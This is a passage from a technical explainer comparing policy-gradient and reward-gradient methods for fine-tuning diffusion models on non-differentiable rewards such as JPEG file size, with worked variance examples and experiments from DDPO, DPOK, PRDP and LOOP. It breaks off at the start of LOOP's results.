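# Fine-tuning diffusion models on rewards that cannot be differentiated: policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods compared

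## The two ways to estimate the gradient of a reward

A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample, such as an image, a video clip or a molecule, through many small denoising steps. It learns those steps in pretraining from a large collection of examples, and its samples then resemble the examples. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that most uses of diffusion models have a downstream goal, such as images that people find attractive or drugs that work, rather than a good fit to the training data. A developer who can turn such a goal into a reward, a number that measures how good a finished sample is, can fine-tune the pretrained model by training it further so that its samples earn higher rewards.

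Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of the model's neural network using a gradient, which is an estimate, for each parameter, of how the average reward would change if that parameter increased slightly. When the reward is a smooth function of the sample, developers can compute this estimate by differentiating the reward. Many rewards can be measured but not differentiated, such as the size of an image file, the number of dogs in a picture or a customer's choice between two designs.

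Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. They need only the reward's value and the probabilities of the random steps that produced the sample. Reward-gradient methods differentiate the reward with respect to the sample, and usually pass the result back through the sampling steps. Each approach uses a statistical estimator much older than diffusion models. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the one behind policy gradients to the 1960s, when it was used to design nuclear reactors, and the one behind reward gradients to work on simulation in the early 1980s.

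### The reverse process

Pretraining begins with clean data. A fixed forward process adds Gaussian noise to an image in T small steps, until practically nothing of the image remains. The network takes a noisy image and the step number as input and learns to predict the noise. Generation then runs in the opposite direction, and this sequence of denoising steps is the reverse process. It starts from x_T, pure Gaussian noise, and each step computes a slightly cleaner state:

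x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t ε_t

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and μ_θ is the mean of the next state. The sampler computes this mean by subtracting a multiple of the predicted noise from x_t and rescaling. ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t is a fixed number that sets its strength at that step. In a text-to-image model, the prompt is also an input to μ_θ. The finished sample is x_0, and the list of states from x_T to x_0 is a trajectory.

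Every step is Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so its probability density has an exact formula. The density of the finished sample has no such formula, because many trajectories can end in the same x_0 and the density is an integral over all of them. Black and colleagues therefore use the exact step densities in place of the sample's intractable density.

A flow-matching model, a close relative of the diffusion model, uses a network that learns a velocity v_θ(x, t), the direction and speed at which a point should move at each moment on its way from noise to data. The sampler draws the starting noise and then follows the velocity in small steps, normally without adding more randomness, so the starting noise alone determines the sample. This suits methods that differentiate the sampler, but methods that need step probabilities can only use it if noise is added back to the steps. *Scaling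 Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) starts from this mismatch, noting that current models train by matching velocities and that the likelihood of a generated sample is not directly available.

Three techniques recur in the experiments. Most large image models run the reverse process on latents, compressed arrays that a separate decoder network turns into pixels. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, while its latent typically has shape 4 by 64 by 64, or 16,384 numbers. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt by running the network with and without it and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions, which takes about twice the computation per step. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the pretrained weight matrices and training only a small correction to each. For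 a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) is typical of recent practice. It fine-tunes the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image with low-rank adapters, and turns guidance off in both training and evaluation.

### The objective and its optimum

The simplest objective is the expected reward E[r(x_0)], the average reward over samples from the current model. An undesirable way to maximise it is to produce only the highest-scoring image, which may be a bad image if the reward is an imperfect measure. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

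Many methods therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the fine-tuned model's distribution q away from the pretrained distribution p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With a weight β on the penalty, the objective becomes

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p)

and its optimum has a closed form:

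q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting q* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when q equals q*.

So the ideal fine-tuned model is the pretrained one with its probabilities reweighted. If two images were equally likely before fine-tuning, the one with the higher reward becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when their rewards differ by β, and about 148 times as likely when they differ by 5β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a β near zero makes it collapse onto the top-scoring samples again. An image that had zero probability under the pretrained model still has zero probability, however high its reward.

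Computing the penalty on finished samples would again require the missing density of x_0, so in practice the penalty applies to each denoising step. There both models are Gaussian with the same variance σ_t², and the divergence reduces to |μ_θ − μ_pre|²/(2σ_t²), where μ_θ and μ_pre are the means predicted by the fine-tuned and pretrained models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model that maximises expected reward minus β times the summed step penalties still produces finished samples distributed exactly as q*. The theorem assumes that training can adjust the distribution of the starting noise as well as the steps. The penalty is a smooth function of the parameters whatever the reward, so the difficulty in estimating the gradient comes from the reward term.

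### Which rewards have a gradient

Some rewards have no useful gradient. For example, Black and colleagues trained a model to produce images with small JPEG files. JPEG rounds its numbers before packing them, so a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the file size the same and occasionally makes it jump by a byte. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. An object count behaves the same way because it can only change by whole numbers. So do a classifier's output label and a person's choice between two pictures.

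A single non-differentiable step is enough to make the whole reward non-differentiable. In another experiment by Black and colleagues, a vision-language model called LLaVA describes the image in words, and the reward is the similarity between that description and the prompt. LLaVA and the model that measures similarity are both neural networks, but the words passed between them are discrete. Uehara and colleagues give an example from chemistry. Accurate predictors of molecular properties often work on fingerprints, which are lists of structural features that fixed rules extract from a molecule. The small network that processes the fingerprint is differentiable, but the extraction rules are not.

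Other rewards have a gradient that developers cannot access. For example, a company may offer a scoring model, itself an ordinary neural network, through an interface that returns only a number. Fine-tuning on such a reward calls for the same methods as fine-tuning on file size. Unlike file size, though, the hidden function is probably smooth, so a developer who trains a copy of it has some hope of matching its gradient too.

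The remaining rewards have a gradient that the developer can compute. One example is the aesthetic predictor that Black and colleagues used, a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings. It sits on top of CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers capturing their content. Every operation from pixels to score is differentiable.

The methods a developer can use with human feedback depend on whether fine-tuning queries people directly or a network that imitates them. A person's choice between images has no gradient. A preference model, a network trained on many such choices to predict which image people will prefer, normally has one, but it is the gradient of the model's predictions, including their errors. Similarly, a classifier's label has no gradient, but the score from which it derives the label, such as a probability of 0.83 that the picture shows a cat, normally does.

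Black and colleagues used only the value of the aesthetic predictor, although they could also have used its gradient. The two families can be compared on equal terms only on differentiable rewards like this one. Uehara and colleagues recommend backpropagating the reward when an accurate differentiable one is available, because training is much faster, and using a policy-gradient or reward-weighted method when the feedback is a black box. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) still divides the field into methods for differentiable and non-differentiable rewards.

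### The score-function estimator

Policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods both estimate the gradient of E[r(x)] with respect to θ, where x is sampled from p_θ. The difficulty is that θ does not appear in the reward and affects it only through p_θ. Mohamed and colleagues observe that this leaves two options, differentiating the probabilities or differentiating the path from the parameters through the sample to the reward.

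Differentiating the probabilities gives the score-function estimator. Write the expectation as an integral of p_θ(x) r(x) and move the gradient inside, where it meets only p_θ. Then use the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which is the rule for the derivative of a logarithm. The result is again an expectation:

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[ r(x) ∇_θ log p_θ(x) ]

The score-function estimator draws samples, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the sample's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and averages the results. Following this estimate makes samples with high rewards more likely and samples with low rewards less likely. The estimator uses only the reward's value, so the reward need not be smooth or even continuous. Reinforcement learning researchers call the method REINFORCE, and researchers in other fields call it the likelihood-ratio estimator. "Score" here means the gradient of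 log-probability with respect to the parameters, whereas in the diffusion literature it means the gradient with respect to the sample.

For a diffusion model, the sample in this formula is the whole trajectory. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the estimator is the reward of the finished image times the sum of the gradients of those log-probabilities. For a Gaussian step, the gradient with respect to the mean μ_θ is ε_t/σ_t, the noise the sampler drew divided by the step's standard deviation. The update therefore moves each step's mean towards the noise drawn in high-reward trajectories and away from the noise drawn in low-reward ones.

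The estimator requires the sampler's probabilities to change smoothly with θ and the set of possible outcomes to stay fixed as θ changes. Mohamed and colleagues show how it fails when the second condition is broken, using a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ and a reward equal to x. The true gradient is ½, but the formula gives −½. Gaussian steps avoid this problem because a Gaussian has positive density at every point. A flow-matching sampler without added noise is an extreme case of the problem, because each state has only one possible next state, which moves with θ.

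### Baselines

Suppose that all rewards lie between 100 and 101. The raw estimator then pushes every sample's probability up strongly, and the useful information sits in small differences between large pushes. The remedy is a baseline b, which the estimator subtracts from the reward:

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[ (r(x) − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(x) ]

Subtracting b introduces no bias as long as b does not depend on the sample x. The average of ∇log p_θ(x) is the integral of ∇p_θ(x), which is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0 and the term with b averages to 0. The difference r − b is called the advantage.

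*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a constant baseline and a leave-one-out baseline. In the leave-one-out version, the model generates K images for the same prompt, and the baseline for each image is the average reward of the other K − 1. This baseline adapts to the difficulty of each prompt and keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Subtracting the average of all K rewards, including the image's own, is slightly simpler. It scales the expected gradient by (K − 1)/K but doesn't change its direction.

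GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from language-model training, subtracts the group average and also divides by the group's standard deviation. The division gives prompts with nearly equal rewards the same influence as prompts with widely spread ones, so an update that mixes several prompts no longer exactly follows the gradient of the expected reward.

### The pathwise estimator

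The other option separates the randomness from the parameters. Instead of drawing x from p_θ, draw noise ε from a fixed distribution and compute x = g(ε, θ) with a differentiable function g. The noise no longer depends on θ, so the gradient passes inside the expectation without difficulty and the chain rule does the rest:

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[ ∇_x r(x) · ∂x/∂θ ]

This is the pathwise estimator, which machine-learning papers often call the reparameterisation trick. A denoising step already has the required form, a mean plus σ_t times noise, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses this form to pass a reward gradient into the step. Over a whole trajectory, a change in θ alters both the mean of every step and the state that each step receives from the one before. Differentiating through the sampler accounts for both effects. This requires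 ∇_x r, the gradient of the reward at the finished sample. It also requires that the gradient and expectation can be exchanged, which can fail if the reward has a jump.

When the noise is additive and the reward is differentiable, the two estimators have the same mean. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) restates this result, which follows from integration by parts. Under mild conditions, the average of r(x) ε/σ equals the average slope of r. Where both estimators apply, the choice between them therefore depends on their variance and how much computation each needs.

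Papers differ on how much computation the two estimators need. Mohamed and colleagues assign both the same order of computation per sample. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) count the pathwise estimate as needing more, since it differentiates through the simulation, while the score-function estimate only runs it. For diffusion models, the larger difference is in memory. Both estimates require differentiating the network, but the score-function estimate can do this one step at a time, while the pathwise estimate links the steps together. Uehara and colleagues name memory as the pathwise estimate's main practical weakness.

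### A Gaussian example

A single Gaussian step with a linear reward shows how much the noise in the two gradient estimates can differ. Let x = θ + σε, where θ has one parameter for each of the d coordinates, and let r = a·x, where a is a unit vector. The true gradient is a.

The pathwise estimate is also a, exactly, for every draw of the noise. One sample suffices.

For the score-function estimate, take the mean reward a·θ as the baseline. The advantage is then σ(a·ε), the gradient of the log-probability is ε/σ, and their product is

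(a·ε) ε

The estimator's mean is a, the true gradient. Its average squared length is d + 2, and subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a total variance of d + 1. Each sample has an informative component along a, plus noise in all the directions that don't affect the reward. For a latent of 4 by 64 by 64 numbers, d is 16,384, so reducing the noise to the size of the signal requires averaging about 16,000 samples.

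That figure already includes the reduction in variance from the baseline. Without the baseline, the variance increases by d(a·θ)²/σ². If the mean reward is ten times σ, the total is 101d + 1, or about 1.65 million.

Let x be the sum of T such steps, each with its own parameter. The reward now depends on the noise from all T steps, but the estimate for each step can use only that step's noise, so the variance per step rises to Td + 1. With 50 steps and the same latent, that is about 819,000. If all the steps share one parameter, their signals add up and the ratio of variance to squared signal returns to d + 1. A real network uses the same weights at every step but receives the step number as an input, so it falls somewhere between these cases. Suh and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for control problems with bounded rewards. The score-function variance grows at most in proportion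 to the number of steps times the dimension of the noise, and the bound does not depend on how steep the reward is.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference even in two dimensions, using several estimators to move a Gaussian uphill on a test function. The score-function paths wandered and sometimes failed to reach the optimum, and reusing old samples with importance weights made the wandering much worse. The pathwise runs were steady even when the gradient came from an inaccurate learned copy of the function, so a smooth path is not evidence that the gradient is right.

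### Where the verdict reverses

The pathwise estimate fails if we replace the linear reward with a threshold, where r = 1 if a·x is above 0 and r = 0 otherwise. With a·θ = 0 and σ = 1, half of all samples succeed. Moving θ along a raises the success rate, and the true gradient is 0.399a, where 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. But the reward is locally flat at every sample, so the pathwise estimate is always 0, however many samples are averaged.

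The score-function estimate recovers 0.399a on average, but its variance is high, as is usual for this estimator. With a baseline of ½ the variance is about d/4, and for the latent above it takes some 26,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Suh and colleagues use the one-dimensional version of this reward as their basic counterexample. They note that the pathwise estimates are all zero and therefore have zero variance. A rule that picks the estimator with the lower observed variance would therefore pick the wrong one.

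Suppose the step is smoothed so that the reward climbs from 0 to 1 along a straight ramp of width 0.001. The reward is now continuous and the pathwise estimate is unbiased again, but only about one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. A batch of 64 contains no such sample about 97% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, meaning that the estimator is correct on average over very many samples but wrong in almost every batch of practical size.

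The pathwise estimator can also fail on a continuous reward simply because the reward is steep. In one dimension with σ = 1, let r = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term barely changes the reward, and the true gradient is practically 1. But the slope at any given point is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, so the pathwise variance is about 50. The score-function variance is about 2, almost the same as without the sine term, because that estimator uses the reward's value rather than its slope. Mohamed and colleagues show the same reversal as they increase the frequency of a cosine. The underlying bound on the pathwise variance depends on the square of the steepest slope and not on the dimension.

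In 16,384 dimensions, a ripple of the same size along a would still give a pathwise variance of 50, against about 16,000 for the score function. The slope would have to swing by about 180 instead of 10 for the pathwise estimator to have the higher variance. High dimension therefore strongly favours the pathwise estimator as long as the reward is reasonably smooth. However, slopes can grow large when they compound over many sampling steps, even if each step is gentle.

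Suh and colleagues found cases in simulated physics where each gradient did better than the other. In a pushing task of 200 time steps, the pathwise gradient did better when soft springs modelled the contact between the objects, and the score-function gradient did better when the springs were a hundred times stiffer. In a tennis-like game with a controller of 21 parameters, the pathwise gradient produced a policy that still missed many balls, while the score-function gradient solved the task. These problems are small, so they hardly show the score-function gradient's weakness in high dimensions.

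One response is to mix the estimators, giving more weight to the one with the lower measured variance. This rule needs a safeguard because the step reward's sampled slopes are all 0, so they have no variance and the rule would favour the reward gradient. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) provides a test based on the fact that if a smooth reward varies a lot from sample to sample, its slope should also vary or be large on average. With the paper's settings and σ = 1, the measured variance of the slopes must be at least about 1.4 times the variance of the rewards, minus twice the squared length of the average slope. The linear reward passes this test, but the step reward fails because its slopes have a variance of 0 and the requirement is 0.35, so the method falls back on the score function.

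Onoda and colleagues also obtained strong results on standard robotics tasks without the safeguard of testing for jumps, by weighting the two estimators according to their variance at each time step. They conclude that the main obstacle in those tasks was noise rather than bias from discontinuities. This is encouraging for rewards with a few jumps, but it does not carry over to file sizes and object counts, because those rewards have no usable slope anywhere, whereas a robot simulator has one at most points.

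### From the example to a network

All these figures concern gradients with respect to the sample, with a separate parameter for every coordinate. In a real model the parameters act on the sample through a network, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how much computation training needs. Suppose instead that a single number θ moves x along a fixed direction u of length 1. The score-function estimate becomes (a·ε)(u·ε), with mean a·u and variance 1 + (a·u)². If u is the direction in which the reward increases fastest, the variance is 2 in any dimension. If u is a typical random direction, the signal a·u is tiny and the ratio of variance to squared signal is about d + 1 again. How noisy a policy gradient is in practice therefore depends on which changes to the image the trainable parameters can make, and on how many of those changes affect the reward.

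Training also does not need an accurate gradient at every update. With a small learning rate, the errors in successive updates partly cancel, so the 16,000 samples in the example can be spread over many updates.

Direct measurements of the error are scarce. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* measures it for estimators of the value gradient, which is the slope of expected future reward at an unfinished state. The setting was chosen to match the assumptions of the paper's theory. A stochastic estimator had 13.8 times the variance of a deterministic one that also used a single sample. Squared bias made up less than 2% of the mean squared error in every setting, and the rest was variance.

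## Image file size and DDPO: treating each denoising step as an action

JPEG file size is easy to measure but has no usable gradient. Black and colleagues used it to define two opposite rewards, with minus the file size in kilobytes for compressibility and the file size itself for incompressibility. JPEG uses fewer bytes for smooth areas than for fine texture, so the first reward favours plain images and the second favours busy ones. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), needs only a single reward value for each finished image.

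### The decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy, and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. DDPO describes the reverse process in these terms:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy latent x_t.
- The action is the next latent, x_{t−1}.
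- The policy is the Gaussian denoising step p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).
- The chosen latent becomes part of the next state, with no further randomness.
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero before it.

An image made in 50 denoising steps is therefore an episode of 50 decisions with a single reward at the end.

Treating each denoising step as an action makes the likelihoods exact. The log-probability of one action is −|x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)|²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant. The sampler has already produced x_t and x_{t−1}, so only the mean μ_θ remains to be computed, which takes one evaluation of the network. If the whole image were the action, its likelihood under the policy would be the density of x_0, which is intractable.

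Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a very similar method independently and proved that working with steps leaves the gradient of the expected reward unchanged. They write the density of x_0 as an integral over trajectories and move the gradient inside it, which gives the score-function estimator for a whole trajectory. The starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on θ:

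∇_θ E[r(x_0, c)] = E[ r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

The proof assumes that the trajectory density times the reward, and the gradient of that product, are continuous in θ, and file size qualifies.

### Importance weights and clipping

Black and colleagues tested two versions of DDPO. DDPO-SF, named after the score function, applies the formula directly. It generates a batch of images, scores them and updates the model once. It then discards the batch, because the formula averages over images from the current model and the update has changed that model. Generating a new batch for every update takes a lot of computation, since each image requires 50 evaluations of the network, or 100 with guidance.

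DDPO-IS makes several updates from each batch by importance sampling, which weights old samples to correct for the change in the model. The weight of a step is the ratio

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_old is the model that generated the batch. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain step, that step counts double. An exact correction for a whole trajectory would multiply the ratios of all its steps, and 50 ratios of 1.02 already multiply to 2.7. DDPO-IS gives each step only its own ratio. This keeps the weights smaller, but the estimate becomes approximate as soon as the model has moved.

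Even a single ratio can be far from 1 because a latent has so many coordinates. Suppose an update shifts each of the 16,384 coordinates of a step's mean by 0.01σ_t. The log of the exact density ratio then has mean −0.82 and standard deviation 1.28, so about a third of the ratios fall below 0.12 or above 1.6. A few steps with large ratios can therefore dominate the update.

DDPO-IS limits this effect with clipping, which it takes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises the following for each step:

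min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest endpoint. If the advantage is positive, the expression increases as the step becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1+ε and the gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below 1−ε. A step whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so later updates can still correct it. Fan and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, giving a range of 0.9999 to 1.0001.

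DDPO-IS outperformed DDPO-SF in tests by Black and colleagues. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* compares PPO with and without clipping on rewards for correct colours, shapes and textures. Without clipping, all three rewards rose at first, then became less stable and ended lower than with clipping. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), however, uses DDPO-SF to fine-tune a model that generates several views of one object, with a reward for 3D consistency. It attributes high variance and unstable training to the repeated updates in DDPO-IS. Reusing images means fewer have to be sampled, but the data becomes more out of date with every update, so reuse is most attractive when sampling takes most of the compute.

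### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), an older method, does not use step probabilities. The developer generates images, scores them, and trains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. Like DDPO, RWR uses only the reward's value.

Black and colleagues point to two approximations in RWR. The algorithm only approximately maximises the reward even with exact likelihoods, and the denoising loss does not provide exact likelihoods. Ideally the weight would multiply log p_θ(x_0), the log-likelihood of the finished image, but this is intractable, so the loss replaces it with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the log-likelihood. The noisy images used to compute the ELBO come from the forward process, as in pretraining, rather than from the sampler's trajectory.

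The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is a KL divergence. It compares the forward process's noisy versions of the image with the trajectories by which the model would reach that image. This gap depends on the model's parameters, so an update can raise the ELBO without raising the likelihood by the same amount, or at all.

Black and colleagues compared two variants of DDPO with two variants of RWR on three rewards, and DDPO performed best on each. They attribute RWR's weaker results to the two approximations together. Because the methods differ in both respects, the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the ELBO.

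### Experiments with four rewards

For their main results, Black and colleagues used DDPO-IS to fine-tune the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. For the two file-size rewards and the aesthetic predictor, the prompts only named an animal. The fourth reward measured how well an image matched its prompt. LLaVA described the image, and BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, compared that description with the prompt. These prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: washing dishes, playing chess and riding a bike. The pretrained model often failed at such scenes.

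All four rewards visibly changed the images. The aesthetic model drifted towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, and the alignment model towards a cartoon style. Black and colleagues suggest that most pretraining images of animals doing human things are cartoons, so a cartoon style makes the prompt easier to satisfy. The published aesthetic scores came from a faulty implementation. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) gives a corrected score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries.

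The improvements carried over to prompts outside the training set. The aesthetic model was fine-tuned on only 45 animals, but its new style also appeared on other animals and everyday objects. The alignment model improved on new animals, new activities and combinations of the two. The evidence is a selection of sample images, which does not show how large the effect is.

Given enough training, the model destroyed the meaningful content of its images on every task. The file-size rewards contain no learned model that could be wrong, and a blank image does have a small file size. But these rewards don't depend on whether the image shows the animal, and DDPO as Black and colleagues used it has no term that would preserve it. The LLaVA reward instead scored some images incorrectly. On prompts asking for a certain number of animals, the model learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number,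 and LLaVA scored the text as if it were the right count. Black and colleagues knew of no general method for preventing such over-optimisation.

### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, a preference model, as the reward and added a KL penalty to address over-optimisation. They considered backpropagating through the sampler, but chose a policy gradient because backpropagation over many steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

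They applied the penalty at each denoising step and proved that its sum over the steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained distributions of finished images. A proof in the appendix to *PRDP* (2024), which presents a later method, also gives the gap between the sum and this divergence. The gap equals the average divergence between the two models' distributions over the sequences of intermediate images that lead to the same finished image. The penalty therefore also discourages changes to the intermediate images that would leave the finished images unchanged.

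The exact gradient of this penalty has two parts. The first moves each denoising step closer to the pretrained model's step. The second accounts for how changing an early step changes the states that later steps start from, and therefore their penalties. DPOK omits the second part to save computation, so its update is not the exact gradient of the penalised objective, and training may not converge to the reweighted distribution that is optimal for that objective. Fan and colleagues report that the simplified update works well in practice.

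Most of the experiments trained a separate model for each prompt. For "A green colored rabbit", the model trained without the penalty produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score were high. For "Four roses", the pretrained model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. After fine-tuning, the model drew flowers, and ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

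Fan and colleagues also compared DPOK with reward-weighted training on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the pretrained model. DPOK used the same number of images but generated them with the model as it changed. DPOK reached a higher ImageReward on each of four prompts, and eight human raters preferred its images for both quality and match to the prompt. When trained on 183 prompts at once with 50,000 generated images, DPOK raised the average ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed (5.31 to 5.35).

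For training on many prompts, Fan and colleagues added a learned baseline called a value function, a network that predicts the finished image's reward from an unfinished latent x_t. Subtracting this prediction from the reward removes the part that earlier steps had already determined. The subtraction introduces no bias, because the prediction does not depend on the noise that the sampler draws at that step. If the reward is linear and each step has its own parameters, a perfect value function would roughly halve the average variance compared with a constant baseline. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", the learned value function raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51. DPOK's basic update uses the raw reward, so part of that gain may come from having any baseline.

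### A baseline for each prompt

DDPO reduces variance more simply. It keeps a record of recent rewards for each prompt, subtracts their mean from each new reward and divides by their standard deviation. The records are separate because average reward can differ between prompts. Suppose the reward is for small files, and that pictures of whales average 60 kB and pictures of leopards 120 kB, each with a standard deviation of 10 kB. With a shared baseline of 90 kB, whale pictures get an advantage of about +30, even those that are large for whale pictures, and leopard pictures get about −30. These offsets cancel on average, but they add noise. The mean squared advantage is 1,000 with the shared baseline and 100 with separate ones, so an estimate with the shared baseline needs about ten times as many images for the same accuracy.

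The record is useful only if each prompt comes up often. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues note that DDPO had trained stably on about 400 prompts, and they tried it on more than 100,000. Each training epoch scored one image for each of 512 prompts. Over 1,000 epochs a prompt appeared about five times, too few for a reliable average, so DDPO mostly fell back on a shared baseline. Training failed, with the average score for training prompts on the preference model HPSv2 falling from 0.269 before fine-tuning to 0.246 after it. Some images were meaningless noise. With HPSv2 and a second preference model, PickScore, DDPO scored below the original model in ten of twelve comparisons.

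Deng and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off per-prompt normalisation in a run with only 45 prompts, where DDPO normally works. DDPO became unstable there too, which supports their explanation but does not rule out other difficulties that come with 100,000 varied prompts.

Other versions of DDPO also track rewards for each prompt but change what they record. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes one with a KL penalty and a moving average of rewards for each prompt. It sampled 32 of its 1,600 prompts per epoch, so a given prompt returns only after about 50 epochs, when its average reflects an older model. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* applies the same per-prompt normalisation to both the reward and the KL term.

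### PRDP: regression on reward differences

Deng and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with a regression, which they call proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP). They start from the KL-penalised objective, with the penalty on whole trajectories. Its optimum is again the pretrained distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), with a separate constant Z for each prompt. Taking logarithms gives

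log [ p_θ(trajectory) / p_pre(trajectory) ] = r/β − log Z

Z is intractable, but it is the same for any two images a and b made from the same prompt, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. Write h for the log-ratio on the left. PRDP trains the model to minimise

[ (h_a − h_b) − (r_a − r_b)/β ]²

Each h is a sum of exact Gaussian terms, one per step. If β is 0.1 and image a scores 0.2 higher than image b, the target difference is 2. Fine-tuning should then multiply the pretrained model's likelihood ratio of a's trajectory to b's by about 7.4. Deng and colleagues prove that the loss is zero for every pair exactly when the model is the optimum of the penalised objective. The loss uses only the reward's value, so it doesn't need the reward's gradient.

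The regression is closely related to a policy gradient. At the first update, the fine-tuned and pretrained models are identical, so h is zero for every image and the update is proportional to (r_a − r_b) times the difference between the two images' log-probability gradients. This is the score-function estimate for two images with a leave-one-out baseline, where each image's baseline is the other's reward. PRDP therefore gets a baseline for each prompt from the current pair of images, even if the prompt rarely comes up.

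PRDP also needed clipping, because without it training soon reduced the images to noise. Deng and colleagues clip each step's log-ratio to a small range around its value under the model that generated the batch, and use the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses.

With 45 prompts and 51,200 reward queries, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.347, slightly more than DDPO, which reached 0.340. With more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP reached 0.318 on training prompts, while DDPO dropped to 0.246. PRDP also scored higher than the original model on every group of unseen prompts. Both methods used the same number of reward queries, but in each epoch PRDP used eight images for each of 64 prompts, while DDPO used 512 different prompts. Only PRDP had a KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that PRDP works at this scale, but not that regression is the reason.

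In a further experiment, Deng and colleagues trained PRDP once on images generated by the model as it trained and once on a fixed set of 51,200 images from the pretrained model. The run on fresh images reached the other run's final score after about 10 of its 100 epochs, or roughly 5,000 images. Both runs used the same loss, so this is cleaner evidence than the DPOK comparison that fresh samples matter in themselves.

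The second experiment varied the KL penalty, using the aesthetic predictor as the reward. Both DDPO and PRDP with β = 0.1 ended up producing similar pictures whichever animal the prompt named. With β = 10, PRDP still improved the aesthetic score considerably, and its pictures showed the right animal.

Averaged over independent pairs of images for the same prompt, the squared loss is twice the variance of h − r/β, so training pushes that quantity towards a constant for each prompt. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) explicitly minimises the variance and trains an estimator of the mean alongside the diffusion model, in a set-up that largely follows DDPO.

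### LOOP: several images per prompt with PPO clipping

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* introduces leave-one-out PPO (LOOP), which keeps the clipped, importance-weighted updates of DDPO-IS but uses a leave-one-out baseline over K images per prompt. Unlike DDPO's running average, this baseline is computed only from the current batch. In a small test on the aesthetic reward, it led to higher scores than the running average, and the gap widened during training.

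The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2's denoising network. They used T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether objects have the properties given in the prompt, such as the colors of a black ball next to a white cat. The scores below are average rewards on unseen prompts, and those for the fine-tuned models are also averaged over three training runs.

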